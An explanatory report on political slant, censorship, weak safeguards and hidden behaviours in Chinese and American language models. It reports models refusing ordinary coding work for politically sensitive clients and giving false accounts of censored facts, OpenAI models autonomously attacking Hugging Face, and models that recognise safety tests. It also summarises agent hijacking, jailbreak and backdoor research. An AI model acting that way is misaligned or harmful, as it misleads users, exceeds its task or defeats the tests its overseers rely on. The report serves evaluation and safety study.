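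Researchers can also study the slant by looking for a feature, a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a recognisable idea. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) found a "Chinese government alignment" feature in a DeepSeek-R1 model and another in Qwen3. It used 30 neutral questions, on subjects such as Tibet and press freedom, to measure how much the feature affects the answers. If a slant depends heavily on one such feature, engineers may be able to weaken it without retraining the whole model.

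*R1dacted* uses a simpler comparison to separate political censorship from ordinary caution. It calls a refusal "global" when all the major models refuse, as they do when asked for hacking methods, and "local" when only the Chinese models refuse. Local refusals are unlikely to come from web text alone, because American developers train on much of the same text and their models answer.

DeepSeek's official app adds a filter to the model. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), software on the company's servers monitors prompts and answers, and interrupts or overwrites replies about subjects such as Tiananmen or Taiwan. The filter is clearly intentional, but another company can host the same model without it. To tell whether replies are filtered this way, users need to know who runs the service more than where the model came from.

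### State media in the text everyone collects

American models also learn from text that the Chinese state has shaped, even though their developers do not have to satisfy Chinese regulators. The main evidence is *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues, published in *Nature* in May 2026.

The researchers began with CulturaX, an open collection of web text that includes 189.5 million documents in Chinese. They compared these with newspaper articles that follow a government script and with articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, the party's study app. Their companion page, *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, explains the matching. They cut each document into runs of five words and computed the cosine similarity

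cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where u and v record how often each run appears in the two documents. Identical documents score 1, and documents with no run in common score 0. The researchers counted any score of 0.2 or more as a match. Two documents with 100 different runs each would reach this threshold by sharing 20 of them, so a match may be a page that quotes state media at length rather than a copy.

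By this measure, 1.64% of the Chinese documents, about 3.1 million, matched state material. That is about 41 times the share that comes from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention the party's plenums (meetings of its Central Committee), 24% matched. State text is therefore most common in the material from which a model would learn about Chinese politics. Co-author Brandon Stewart told Princeton SPIA (2026) that the same phrases also circulate through reposts and ordinary web pages, so excluding official news sites would not solve the problem.

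Commercial developers keep their training data secret, so the researchers looked for traces of state media in the finished models. They gave each model the first half of a distinctive state media phrase and checked whether it produced the second half. The models completed these phrases 3 to 10% of the time, at least as often as they completed phrases from the general web.

To test cause and effect, Waight and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta, on state-scripted documents. According to Osmonbekov, they chose it because its original training data contained little or no Chinese state media. After only 6,400 documents, the retrained model gave the more pro-government answer in nearly 80% of comparisons with the original on questions about China asked in Chinese. A result of 50% would have meant no difference. When asked whether China is an autocracy,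 the original model answered that it is. After 64,000 documents, the retrained model called China a democracy and used the party's own language about "people's democracy".

The 80% figure measures how often the answers shifted, not how far. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* reports that unscripted state media and ordinary web text from CulturaX also made the model more favourable, though less than scripted news did. The ordinary text may have had this effect because it contains state material or because of some other feature of Chinese-language writing. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* adds that a model gives extra weight to documents it has seen recently. The experiment therefore shows that state media can shift a model's politics, but not how much of a commercial model's slant comes from state media.

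The researchers also put the same political questions to commercial American models in Chinese and in English. Nine human judges, who did not know which language each question had been asked in, rated the answer to the Chinese version as more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3% of comparisons. Osmonbekov's figures for individual models range from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus, with GPT-4o at 84%. These models are now old, but Good Authority reports that the findings held when the researchers repeated their analyses on newer ones.

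The researchers compared 37 countries and found that, where the press is less free, models gave more favourable answers about the government in the country's own language than in English. Answers in the two languages were similar in countries with a free press. This is only a correlation, but it is what one would expect if censored newspapers were shaping the training data. It also makes it less likely that an innocent cause, such as a more deferential style of writing about leaders in Chinese, fully explains a gap between two languages.

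The Chinese state deliberately scripts its newspapers, but the researchers found no evidence that governments had been trying to influence language models. The effect on American chatbots looks like a by-product of controlling what Chinese people read. That may change, because governments now have a reason to publish text to influence the models. Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, also draws this risk from the study.

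When a slant comes from web text, the language of the question predicts it better than the developer's nationality does. But when CAISI questioned models in Chinese, the American ones repeated far fewer party narratives than DeepSeek V3.1, so shared web text probably explains only a small part of V3.1's score. The rest could come from DeepSeek's later training or from a larger share of Chinese text in its pretraining data.

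American developers can also import foreign speech restrictions through their own safety training, without any request from Beijing. Osmonbekov describes a test by Meta's Oversight Board in which Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused all five requests for a protest flyer against Xi Jinping but fulfilled all five requests for one against Donald Trump. It justified one refusal on the grounds that such criticism could be "sensitive or illegal" in China.

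### Can a later developer remove it?

Open weights let anyone try to undo what the original developer did. *Six misconceptions about large language models* describes two approaches used on R1. One is to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, in this case factual answers to questions it used to avoid. The other is to find the parameters most closely linked to censorship and edit or remove them. In both cases, the people who modified the model report that it refuses fewer political questions and keeps most of its reasoning ability.

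The China Media Project is more sceptical. Its study *Guided Intelligence* discusses "abliterated" versions of DeepSeek, which other developers had altered to stop the model from refusing questions. These versions answered the forbidden questions, but their answers still contained official framing. The researchers tested models from ten companies, including new models built on Chinese ones, and found some official framing in all of them. The study is qualitative, so it cannot show how much of the slant remained or how often an ordinary user would notice it.

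The two accounts are compatible if refusals are easier to remove than slanted statements. Refusal is a fairly uniform behaviour, and engineers can tell at once whether it has gone. A slant may be spread over thousands of facts and turns of phrase, some of them from pretraining. A company that "uncensors" a Chinese model and then checks only whether it answers questions about Tiananmen would miss any slant that remains. The company would do better to test whether the model agrees with false claims, as CAISI did.

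### Does it pass to a new model?

Many companies use a Chinese model only for distillation. They train another model (the student) on the outputs of the Chinese model (the teacher), often to get a cheap model for one kind of work. Political content could pass to the student if the outputs discussed politics. Experiments have shown that it can also pass through outputs on unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call subliminal learning.

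In July 2026, CTGT, a San Francisco company, tested whether distillation transfers censorship from one model to another. Its chief executive, Cyril Gorlla, described the work on the forum Hacker News, under the username cgorlla, in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*. CTGT distilled DeepSeek V4 Flash into versions of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, using financial problems with no China-sensitive content as training material.

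CTGT wrote 152 matched pairs of prompts, much as the researchers behind *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* had done. One pair set the Great Leap Forward beside the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four AI models from different American companies scored every answer from 0 to 100, and their scores agreed closely with a sample of 96 human ones (a correlation of 0.948). The measure of censorship is the average gap within the pairs,

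G = (1/N) × Σ (c_k − d_k),

where N is the number of pairs, c_k is the score for the Chinese subject in pair k, and d_k is the score for its partner. On the core political pairs, DeepSeek's gap was 45.45 points, about seven standard deviations from what chance would produce. If a student had inherited the censorship, its gap would have been larger than that of the gpt-oss model it started from. Every student stayed within one point.

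In an example from Semafor, which first reported the work, the DeepSeek model answered a question about Uyghur detention camps by claiming there was no evidence that they existed, while the student described "internment-type facilities". CTGT's experiment doesn't support the article's suggestion that censorship is easy to strip away. The student began as an American model without the censorship, and training it on a few financial exercises didn't add any. The experiment therefore didn't test whether censorship can be removed from a model that already has it.

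Several Hacker News readers thought the result was obvious because the training data had nothing to do with China. Gorlla replied that CTGT had expected it, but companies needed data, and most of them distil models for narrow tasks like this one. The result was also predictable from earlier research, in which subliminal learning occurred mainly between models with the same starting weights. DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models don't share starting weights. CTGT tested only one teacher and one family of students. It plans to test a Chinese teacher with a student built on a Chinese model such as Qwen, the pairing in which Gorlla considers inheritance most likely.

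CTGT also has a commercial interest in the answer. It sells customised models to financial firms and other regulated businesses, and Gorlla says fear of inherited censorship has made these customers hesitate to use Chinese models. Semafor notes that CTGT does not use Chinese models in the ones it sells, which weakens the conflict of interest. CTGT released its prompts, scoring rules and code, so others can check the result.

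Independent work gives a reason not to generalise from it. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) altered the internal activity of two teacher models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to give them an undesirable trait. They then trained student models only on the teachers' harmless outputs and tested them with 100 prompts from JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests. The trait passed to the students of both teachers, though with Llama-2 the transfer showed a sharp threshold as the researchers strengthened the alteration. The researchers induced this trait, and it concerned harmful requests rather than Chinese politics, but the result shows that a student trained only on harmless data can still acquire an undesirable trait from its teacher.

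Distillation and fine-tuning also make a model's national origin harder to establish. According to *Guided Intelligence*, Alibaba's Qwen was the base for 39% of the new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in the first half of 2025, and the licences of Chinese open models generally do not require companies to disclose which one they used. Cursor, an American company, drew criticism in March 2026 for building its Composer 2 coding model on Moonshot AI's Kimi 2.5. A buyer who screens models by the seller's nationality would accept Composer 2 and reject a Chinese company's model even if its developer had removed the slant. Testing the finished model in the languages and on the subjects its users need would avoid both mistakes.

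## What did the evaluations find about weak safeguards?

In September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models would help a stranger write malware and let one take over a user's email account. Chinese law gives developers a reason to put political limits into their models, but it doesn't explain these weaknesses. In July 2026, CAISI found a more mixed record in Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which resisted some attacks well but did not resist one kind of dangerous request at all.

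### The DeepSeek results

CAISI tested each model with overtly malicious requests and a common jailbreaking technique. NIST reports that R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, answered 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Ticong reports that DeepSeek complied in 95 to 100% of tests and the American models in 5 to 12%, on requests for things like phishing messages and malware. The two accounts probably cover different models or sets of requests, but in both, a publicly available jailbreak removed nearly all of DeepSeek's resistance.

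Chance is very unlikely to explain the 86-point gap. Even if CAISI had used only 30 requests, the gap would be about 13 standard errors, whereas the English-language gap in party narratives was about one.

The hijacking result is harder to interpret because NIST's summary leaves out the underlying rates. NIST reports that agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than agents based on American frontier models to follow planted instructions. If that figure is one average rate divided by another, the American rate can't have been above 1/12, or about 8%, because R1-0528's rate can't exceed 100%. The ratio would be the same whether the rates were 1% and 12% or 8% and 96%. A company might accept a 12% rate for an agent that only sorts newsletters, but a 96% rate would make an agent too risky to give access to an email account.

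V3.1 was DeepSeek's most capable model but not its most secure. A buyer who chose it for its capability would therefore have got weaker protection than these figures suggest.

The two weaknesses call for different responses. Users can avoid the risk of hijacking by choosing another model, but that doesn't protect anyone from phishing emails written with a jailbroken one. For example, an American agency that bans DeepSeek from its computers protects itself from hijacked DeepSeek agents, but the ban doesn't stop a criminal from downloading the same model.

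### GLM-5.2's mixed record

CAISI described its tests of GLM-5.2 in much more detail. For hijacking, it collected 31 publicly available attacks and combined four tasks an attacker might want done with three places to hide the instructions in its simulated office. For each model and combination, it picked the attack that worked best on one set of scenarios. Real attackers would also use whatever works best. CAISI then measured that attack on a separate set of scenarios. The best of 31 attacks on any one set will have been partly lucky, so its score on that set would exaggerate the danger.

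None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI does not state how many scenarios it used, which affects how much a score of zero can prove. With *n* independent scenarios and no successes, the true rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

at the usual 95% confidence level. That is 22% for 12 scenarios and 2.5% for 120.

Known attacks are also the easiest for a developer to prepare for. CAISI saw this with an American model, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The upgrade resisted the old attacks much better than its predecessor, but attacks succeeded far more often when CAISI and British testers wrote new ones for that model.

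CAISI therefore also tested GLM-5.2 with an automated system that tries one candidate attack after another to find ones that work on a given model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This part of the test covered only one attacker task and one place to hide the attack, so it supports the ranking better than any particular attack success rate.

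The results for misuse depended on how openly the request stated its purpose. CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each clearly stating a malicious or unauthorised aim. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI applied the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. CAISI also checked how many of the relevant details each answer contained, since a model may comply without giving useful help. The most effective jailbreak tended to make GLM-5.2's answers less detailed.

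CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. In each task, the model works as an agent on a real vulnerability in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. CAISI counted how many messages, up to 300, the model completed before it or a filter around it refused to continue, and GLM-5.2 never refused.

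These results are consistent with each other if GLM-5.2 responds to the stated intention rather than the work itself. A criminal could then get help by leaving out the motive. But the ExploitBench tasks don't state a malicious purpose, and software defenders also build exploits to find out how serious a flaw is. A model that refused all such work would be of little use to them.

In biology, GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive questions than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but far more than the American ones, and in greater detail. CAISI scored whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but did not check whether the answers were correct, so a wrong answer would count against GLM-5.2 even though it might not help anyone make a weapon.

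SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, judged the same model more harshly. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber tasks and none of its dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. The cyber result agrees with CAISI's finding on exploit development. But CAISI saw GLM-5.2 decline some biology questions, so the two groups probably asked about different things.

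The safeguards on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 hindered UK AISI and CAISI no more than GLM-5.2's had. They did not prevent the model from attempting exploit development or offensive operations. Kimi K3 was also better at attacks, scoring 32% on ExploitBench compared with GLM-5.2's 24%. But it did not achieve arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, on any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest American models did so on an average of 20.

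### Which safeguards were switched on

CAISI did not always compare American and Chinese models with the same layers of protection in place. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, every model kept its model-level safeguards, but the system-level filters varied from test to test.

| Test | Filters on closed US models | Filters on Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 assessment: capability | Off | None added |
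| GLM-5.2 assessment: hijacking and safeguards | On, as in the public versions | None added |
| Kimi K3 assessment: cyber capability | Off | Not stated |

The second row matters most. If a model answers a share *m* of harmful requests and its filter lets through a share *f* of those answers, the tester sees a compliance rate of *m* × *f*. Suppose an American and a Chinese developer train their models equally well, and each model answers 40% of harmful requests without a filter. If the American model is tested with a filter that catches 90% of its harmful answers, its measured rate falls to 4%, while the Chinese model, tested without one, stays at 40%. The measured rates would differ tenfold even though the models were trained equally well.

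CAISI's design is reasonable because it reproduces what an attacker would face. The public can use Opus 4.8 only through Anthropic's filters, but anyone can run GLM-5.2 without filters. The results are therefore a fair guide to how easily people can misuse each model in practice. They are weaker evidence of how carefully Z.ai trained GLM-5.2, because the American models' scores reflect both training and filtering.

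CAISI ran the weights itself, so its results also leave out any protections that Z.ai adds to its online service, and many customers may use a better protected version than the one CAISI tested. A tester could measure the effect of a developer's filter by running the same model with the filter on and off. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, made a similar comparison between Moonshot AI's hosted service, with its filter on, and a copy of the weights without a filter. But only the hosted version reasoned before answering, so any difference between the two could come from the reasoning instead of the filter.

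The leading American models got much further than Kimi K3 in the simulated network attack, but with their filters off. A criminal using the public versions, which have the filters on, might get less help than from Kimi K3. The American lead in these tests is therefore a poor measure of which models currently pose the greater risk of misuse.

Filters may also limit what a rival can copy from a model. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 does better on general benchmarks than on cyberattacks, since Anthropic's filters block advanced offensive requests and would have kept that material out of the copied answers. This is plausible, but the test scores cannot confirm it.

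Even if GLM-5.2 had earned a perfect score, its safeguards would have offered limited protection. CAISI tested what people can get from the model with prompts alone, not what they can get from an abliterated copy, which has been modified to stop it from refusing requests. CAISI therefore calls its results a lower bound on how easy misuse is. The same would apply to any open-weight model, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. A developer can patch a closed model that proves easy to jailbreak, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. UK AISI also notes that developers who publish weights lose safeguards such as monitoring.

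### Country, company or open weights?

Comparing DeepSeek with an American open-weight model would best separate the effect of publishing weights from the effect of a developer's nationality. CAISI's 2025 sample included one, gpt-oss, but NIST's summary combines the results for the American models. If Ticong's range of 5 to 12% includes gpt-oss, then public jailbreaks worked on an American open-weight model no more than 12% of the time, while they worked on DeepSeek almost every time. In that case, open weights alone would not explain DeepSeek's result.

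Other tests confirm that several Chinese models rarely refuse harmful requests. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) measured refusal rates of 3.3% for DeepSeek-V3 and 1.3% to 3.1% for three of Alibaba's Qwen models on one set of harmful chemistry questions. *BioTIER* (2026) tested 52 models on high-risk biology prompts that a model ought to refuse. DeepSeek-V3.1 came last, handling 5.6% of them correctly, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with 96.4%.

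But scores on the same test also differed considerably between models from a single American company. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 41.1% and its Claude Sonnet 4 scored 28.1%. *BioTIER* attributes the pattern to the stricter protections Anthropic applies to its most capable models. If so, Anthropic knew how to make a model refuse these questions and focused on the models it considered most dangerous.

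Safeguards also vary among American companies. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, estimated what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four leading American models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the costs varied more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak (one that works across many requests) costing less than an estimated $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. It found hundreds for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web.

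Those results also count against the idea that weak safeguards are simply due to a lack of money. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI, so it may well have had less to spend on safeguards than its American rivals. But a lack of money doesn't explain Google's results.

The developers' priorities explain more of the weakness in safeguards. On *ELBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models used in education, the Chinese models scored between 94.7% and 99.7% on the tasks that call for a refusal, while the American models scored between 39.5% and 50.4%. Every model answered nearly all of the harmless questions, so the Chinese models were not simply refusing everything. The refusal tasks include region-specific subjects as well as universally recognised harms, so some of the Chinese lead may reflect Chinese content rules. Still, developers whose models refuse 95% of the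 time in one setting and 3% in another can evidently train refusals.

Several of the Chinese models refused less reliably when *ELBench* used adversarial prompts. They scored between 40% and 70%, while GPT-5.4 scored 100% and Claude 90.2%. CAISI found the same weakness in DeepSeek. A model trained mainly against plain questions can do well on a checklist and still comply when someone rewords the request.

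Regulation probably influences these choices. Graham Webster of Stanford said in The Next Web that Beijing's rules are aimed more at political content and social stability than at catastrophic cyber or biological misuse, and the Chinese test standards suggest much the same. A developer's country can therefore affect its safeguards through regulation, but this influence is weaker and easier to change than the phrase "adversary AI" implies. If Chinese regulators seriously tested for help with biological weapons, Chinese models would probably start refusing such requests more often.

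Z.ai's conduct has been inconsistent. It published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. It trained the successor, GLM-5.3, specifically to find security flaws, then warned that the model had become so good at this that it would delay the public release of the weights by two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai planned to use the time to strengthen its safety controls and give selected security partners access. The delay suggests that Z.ai took the danger seriously, and it could give defenders a head start, but access controls stop working once the weights are public.

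### Misuse and a model's own aims

A jailbroken model does what its user asks, even though the public and its developer wanted it to refuse. A hijacked agent stops serving its user because it treats an attacker's text as legitimate instructions. In both cases, the aim comes from a person, not the model.

Alignment researchers also worry about a third case, in which a model pursues a goal that nobody gave it. Neither the 94% nor the 12-fold figure measures this. How often a model answers malicious requests does not show whether it has aims of its own, and even a model that refuses them all could do harm on its own initiative. The remedies also differ, because a filter that scans for questions about malware will not detect an agent that exceeds its limits during an innocent task. Agarwal's audit therefore examines misalignment in agents separately from resistance to jailbreaks.

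In FAR.AI's tests in July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack. But that same month, OpenAI models, not necessarily including GPT-5.6 Sol, autonomously attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a target nobody had given them. Hugging Face defended itself with help from GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that CAISI had marked down for never refusing exploit work.

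## Have hidden behaviours been found in Chinese models?

Nobody has publicly shown that a Chinese developer planted a backdoor in one of its models. Researchers have found other behaviours in these models that a user would probably not notice, and people often confuse them with backdoors in public debate. If an American electricity company used a Chinese model to write software and answer questions, four different things could be hidden from the company.

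| Hidden behaviour | Example | Does someone have to intend it? |
|---|---|---|
| Planted backdoor | The developer trained the model to write a security hole whenever a prompt mentions an American power grid | Yes |
| Side effect of training | The model writes worse code for clients in Tibet because of what it learned to associate with the word | No |
| Withheld knowledge | The model has learned what happened in Tiananmen Square but gives a false account | Usually, since developers train models to avoid the subject |
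| Test recognition | The model behaves better when it recognises a safety test | No |

A company should stop using a model that contains a backdoor, because a backdoor is an attack, whereas a side effect is a defect that the developer might fix if someone reported it.

### Backdoors

CAISI's mandate from the U.S. Department of Commerce mentions backdoors, but CAISI reports no test for one in its five releases on Chinese models. The closest test is its hijacking exercise, in which the hostile instructions are in an email or document, where a defender can find them. A backdoor would be in the model's weights, and the email that triggered it could look harmless.

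In July 2026 Semafor reported that US officials feared Chinese models might contain backdoors that could pass users' information to outsiders. It added that the fear had "never been established with any solid evidence".

The most recent official statement came on 20 November 2026, when the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the CCP published the results of a seven-month investigation, which included classified briefings and internal evaluation records from American companies. The committees do not claim in any of their five headline findings that anyone has discovered a backdoor. Their fifth finding is that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The committees also wrote a classified annex, so they may have seen more than they published.

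Two other problems are easy to confuse with a backdoor in a model. One is the flow of data from DeepSeek's app to China, which the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) criticised. The app sends this data without a secret trigger. The other is a backdoor in the software that a model writes, such as a hidden administrator password. A model could produce one because of a backdoor in its weights or because it copied bad code from its training data.

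When a company runs a model on its own machines, a backdoor meant to steal information would work only if the company gave the model tools and an outside connection, which it can restrict and monitor. Insecure code written by the model is harder to contain, because the company installs it and may run it for years. This is one reason the most detailed research on hidden behaviour in Chinese models has been about programming.

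### Political words and insecure code

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) is the best-known study. Researchers at the American cybersecurity company asked DeepSeek-R1 for code and added irrelevant details about the client. In one prompt, they said the code was for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. They ran the raw weights, so the filter on DeepSeek's app could not affect the results.

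They combined 50 programming tasks with 121 descriptions of the client and sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. Another language model graded the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A human analyst graded 85 of the answers as a check. Judged against those grades, the automatic grader was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

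R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when prompts had no added details, and 27.2% of the time when the client was an industrial control system in Tibet. The relative increase is 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as "almost 50%". CrowdStrike also found significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China.

The Tibet result is weaker than it looks. Each description of the client produced only 250 answers. If they are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is roughly

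√(0.19 × 0.81/250 + 0.272 × 0.728/250) ≈ 3.8 points,

and the gap is about 2.2 standard errors. That would be fair evidence from a single comparison. But CrowdStrike tested 120 descriptions against the baseline, and even if none of them had any real effect, one or two would probably show a rise this large by chance. The better argument for a real effect is that several politically sensitive terms pointed the same way. CrowdStrike does not publish the rate for each description, so readers can't check how consistent the pattern was.

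Its finding on refusals is much stronger. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always complied. In its visible reasoning, R1 often planned the whole program and then gave only a one-line refusal. Since the researchers had added no filter, R1 must have learned to refuse in training.

CrowdStrike says it does not have enough information to explain the insecure code, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to produce it. It suggests the cause may be emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on one kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated ways. Political training may have taught R1 to associate "Uyghurs" or "Falun Gong" with something bad, which then lowered the quality of its work.

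There is some evidence that models can have hidden behaviours. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 on mixtures of insecure code and examples of good conduct. All three seemed aligned in standard tests, whatever the mixture, but gave misaligned answers when the researchers added a system prompt about coding. Models trained on more insecure code gave such answers more often. So a model can acquire something that works like a trigger without anyone choosing it, and this happened in American models as well as a Chinese one.

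But one detail counts against CrowdStrike's explanation. CrowdStrike saw the same biases, often in a more extreme form, in a smaller model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 into Meta's Llama. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* excluded that model because it told significantly fewer falsehoods about Chinese politics than R1 did. If political training caused the insecure code, the less censored model should have shown weaker biases.

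The clients named in CrowdStrike's tests include the Islamic State, which Western developers also train their models not to help. CrowdStrike does not report whether R1 wrote worse code for the Islamic State too. If it did, the cause would more likely be a general reaction to disapproved groups than anything specific to Beijing's enemies.

### Do newer models do the same?

The nearest thing to a replication is *What’s in America’s Code?* (2026), by Booz Allen Hamilton, a large US government contractor. In May 2026, Booz Allen tested four Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6. For the main comparison, it asked each model to build an internal administration tool, once for an unspecified client and once for a US government agency. In a separate test, it asked for software that a US agency might want and Beijing would oppose, such as a platform for Chinese whistleblowers.

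| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US government client | Refusal rate on tasks sensitive to Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | About 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% | 2% |

Fox News reported the results under a headline about "sleeper agent fears", but Booz Allen says it did not see the models insert backdoors into code and has no proof that the flaws were intentional. It still recommends banning the Chinese models it tested from government and critical infrastructure. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026) points out that Booz Allen sells AI evaluation services.

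The figures don't show a common Chinese trait. Kimi K2.5 wrote the most secure code of all five models, including the American one, and the change for DeepSeek was very small. Only Qwen3-Coder stands out, and its 130% may rest on few answers. *What's in America's Code? (Technical Appendix)* reports 3,389 test runs, but Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities, mainly because of refusals. That is about 200 per model, spread across 27 client descriptions, several tasks and two languages. Booz Allen repeated its key tests up to 15 times but gives no margin of error for the 130%.

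The appendix also contradicts the main results on refusals. It says that every Chinese model refused the China version of each sensitive task "in all cases" and accepted a matching version about Russia. That cannot be true of DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose average refusal rate was 8%. The Russian versions were a good idea because they distinguish reluctance to help the US government from reluctance to oppose Beijing, but Booz Allen would need to publish the refusal count for each pair before anyone could rely on the results.

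These tests also do not show whether CrowdStrike's finding holds for newer models. Booz Allen's main comparison concerns American government clients, while CrowdStrike's striking results involved Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong. Booz Allen included those groups too, but published no vulnerability scores for them and said only that some politically sensitive topics led to "noticeably more vulnerable code".

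One of its examples suggests how bad code could arise without sabotage. When a user asked for air-defence software, MiniMax M2.5 cited a rule against military work in its reasoning, then wrote the program anyway. The code tried to load six software packages that do not exist. A model may simply do a job badly when the request conflicts with a rule, though a single run can't establish that the conflict was the cause here.

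*SecDrift* (2026) tested whether naming the client's industry changes the security of a model's code, compared with placebo wording of similar length and detail. It found no significant effect in either direction. The study covered industries, not political groups, so it doesn't refute CrowdStrike's findings, but it makes it less likely that merely mentioning an important client lowers the quality of the code. The automatic grading tool also missed many flaws, since human reviewers found them in 26.7% of 90 programs from six categories where the tool had found none.

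### Facts that models withhold

The evidence is much better for withheld knowledge, because researchers can compare a model's answers with known facts. A model may also answer falsely because it never learned the truth, so *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed* used questions that Alibaba's Qwen3-32B usually answered badly but sometimes answered well.

The researchers asked two Qwen3 models each of 90 questions ten times and compared the answers with a list of more than 1,500 facts. Across the ten attempts, the smaller model revealed 26% of the facts. After they trained it further on examples of honest behaviour, it revealed 73%. The examples had nothing to do with the censored subjects, so the model must already have learned the facts.

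The researchers also got more honest answers without retraining, by filling the prompt with truthful answers to unrelated questions or by having the model continue a plain text instead of replying as a chatbot. Both methods also worked on three much larger models, DeepSeek-R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, which had all scored below 30 out of 100 for honesty. But even random chat in the prompt made the answers more honest, so filling the prompt with truthful answers may work mostly by disrupting the censorship and only partly by encouraging honesty.

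The researchers also tried to detect false answers. The simplest method was to show a model its own answer as though another model had written it, and ask whether the answer was accurate. This worked nearly as well as asking an uncensored American model. A company could use this method to screen a Chinese model's output cheaply, though no technique in the study eliminated the falsehoods.

These results are encouraging for anyone looking for hidden behaviour, but political censorship is an easy case. The censored subjects are well known, and the researchers had a list of correct answers. Someone looking for a backdoor would not know what to ask about or have a list of answers to check against. The researchers also examined the models' internal features, a method that has helped uncover hidden objectives in specially trained models, but found no evidence that it was effective at revealing the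 censored facts.

### Models that recognise a test

Even a well-designed test can mislead if the model behaves differently during tests. Neo Research, a safety evaluation company in Singapore, tested several models with a version of Anthropic's misalignment test, which places a model in a fictional situation where someone threatens its goals or its continued operation. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* gives the "evaluation awareness" scores that Neo Research published in June 2026: 60% for Kimi K2.6, 39% for GLM 5.1, 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and nearly 80% for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus.

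The article treats the score as the share of cases in which a model both recognised the test and changed its behaviour. These are separate things. A student who realises that the person on the phone is a mystery shopper may be politer than usual or may carry on as before. If a model recognises a test in a share *a* of cases, misbehaves at rate *m*ₜ when it does and at rate *m*ᵣ when it does not, the tester will observe

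*m* = *a* × *m*ₜ + (1 − *a*) × *m*ᵣ.

Suppose *a* is 60% and the model misbehaves in 20% of the situations it takes to be real. If it always behaves well in tests it recognises, the tester will see misbehaviour in 8% of tests and badly underestimate the danger. If recognition makes no difference, the tester will see the true rate of 20%. The tester can't tell which case applies from the awareness score alone.

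DeepSeek's low score is not necessarily reassuring either, because a version of the model that reasons better might score higher. Neo Research attributed the score to weaker reasoning, and found passages in which V4 Pro recognised the fictional scenario but failed to act on this consistently.

This problem has little to do with a developer's country, since an American model had the highest score. Clement Neo, the company's co-founder, argues that Western developers such as Anthropic have researched the problem more than Chinese ones. That may help Western developers deal with it sooner, but it doesn't make a test of Claude easier to interpret today.

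### Why finding nothing proves little

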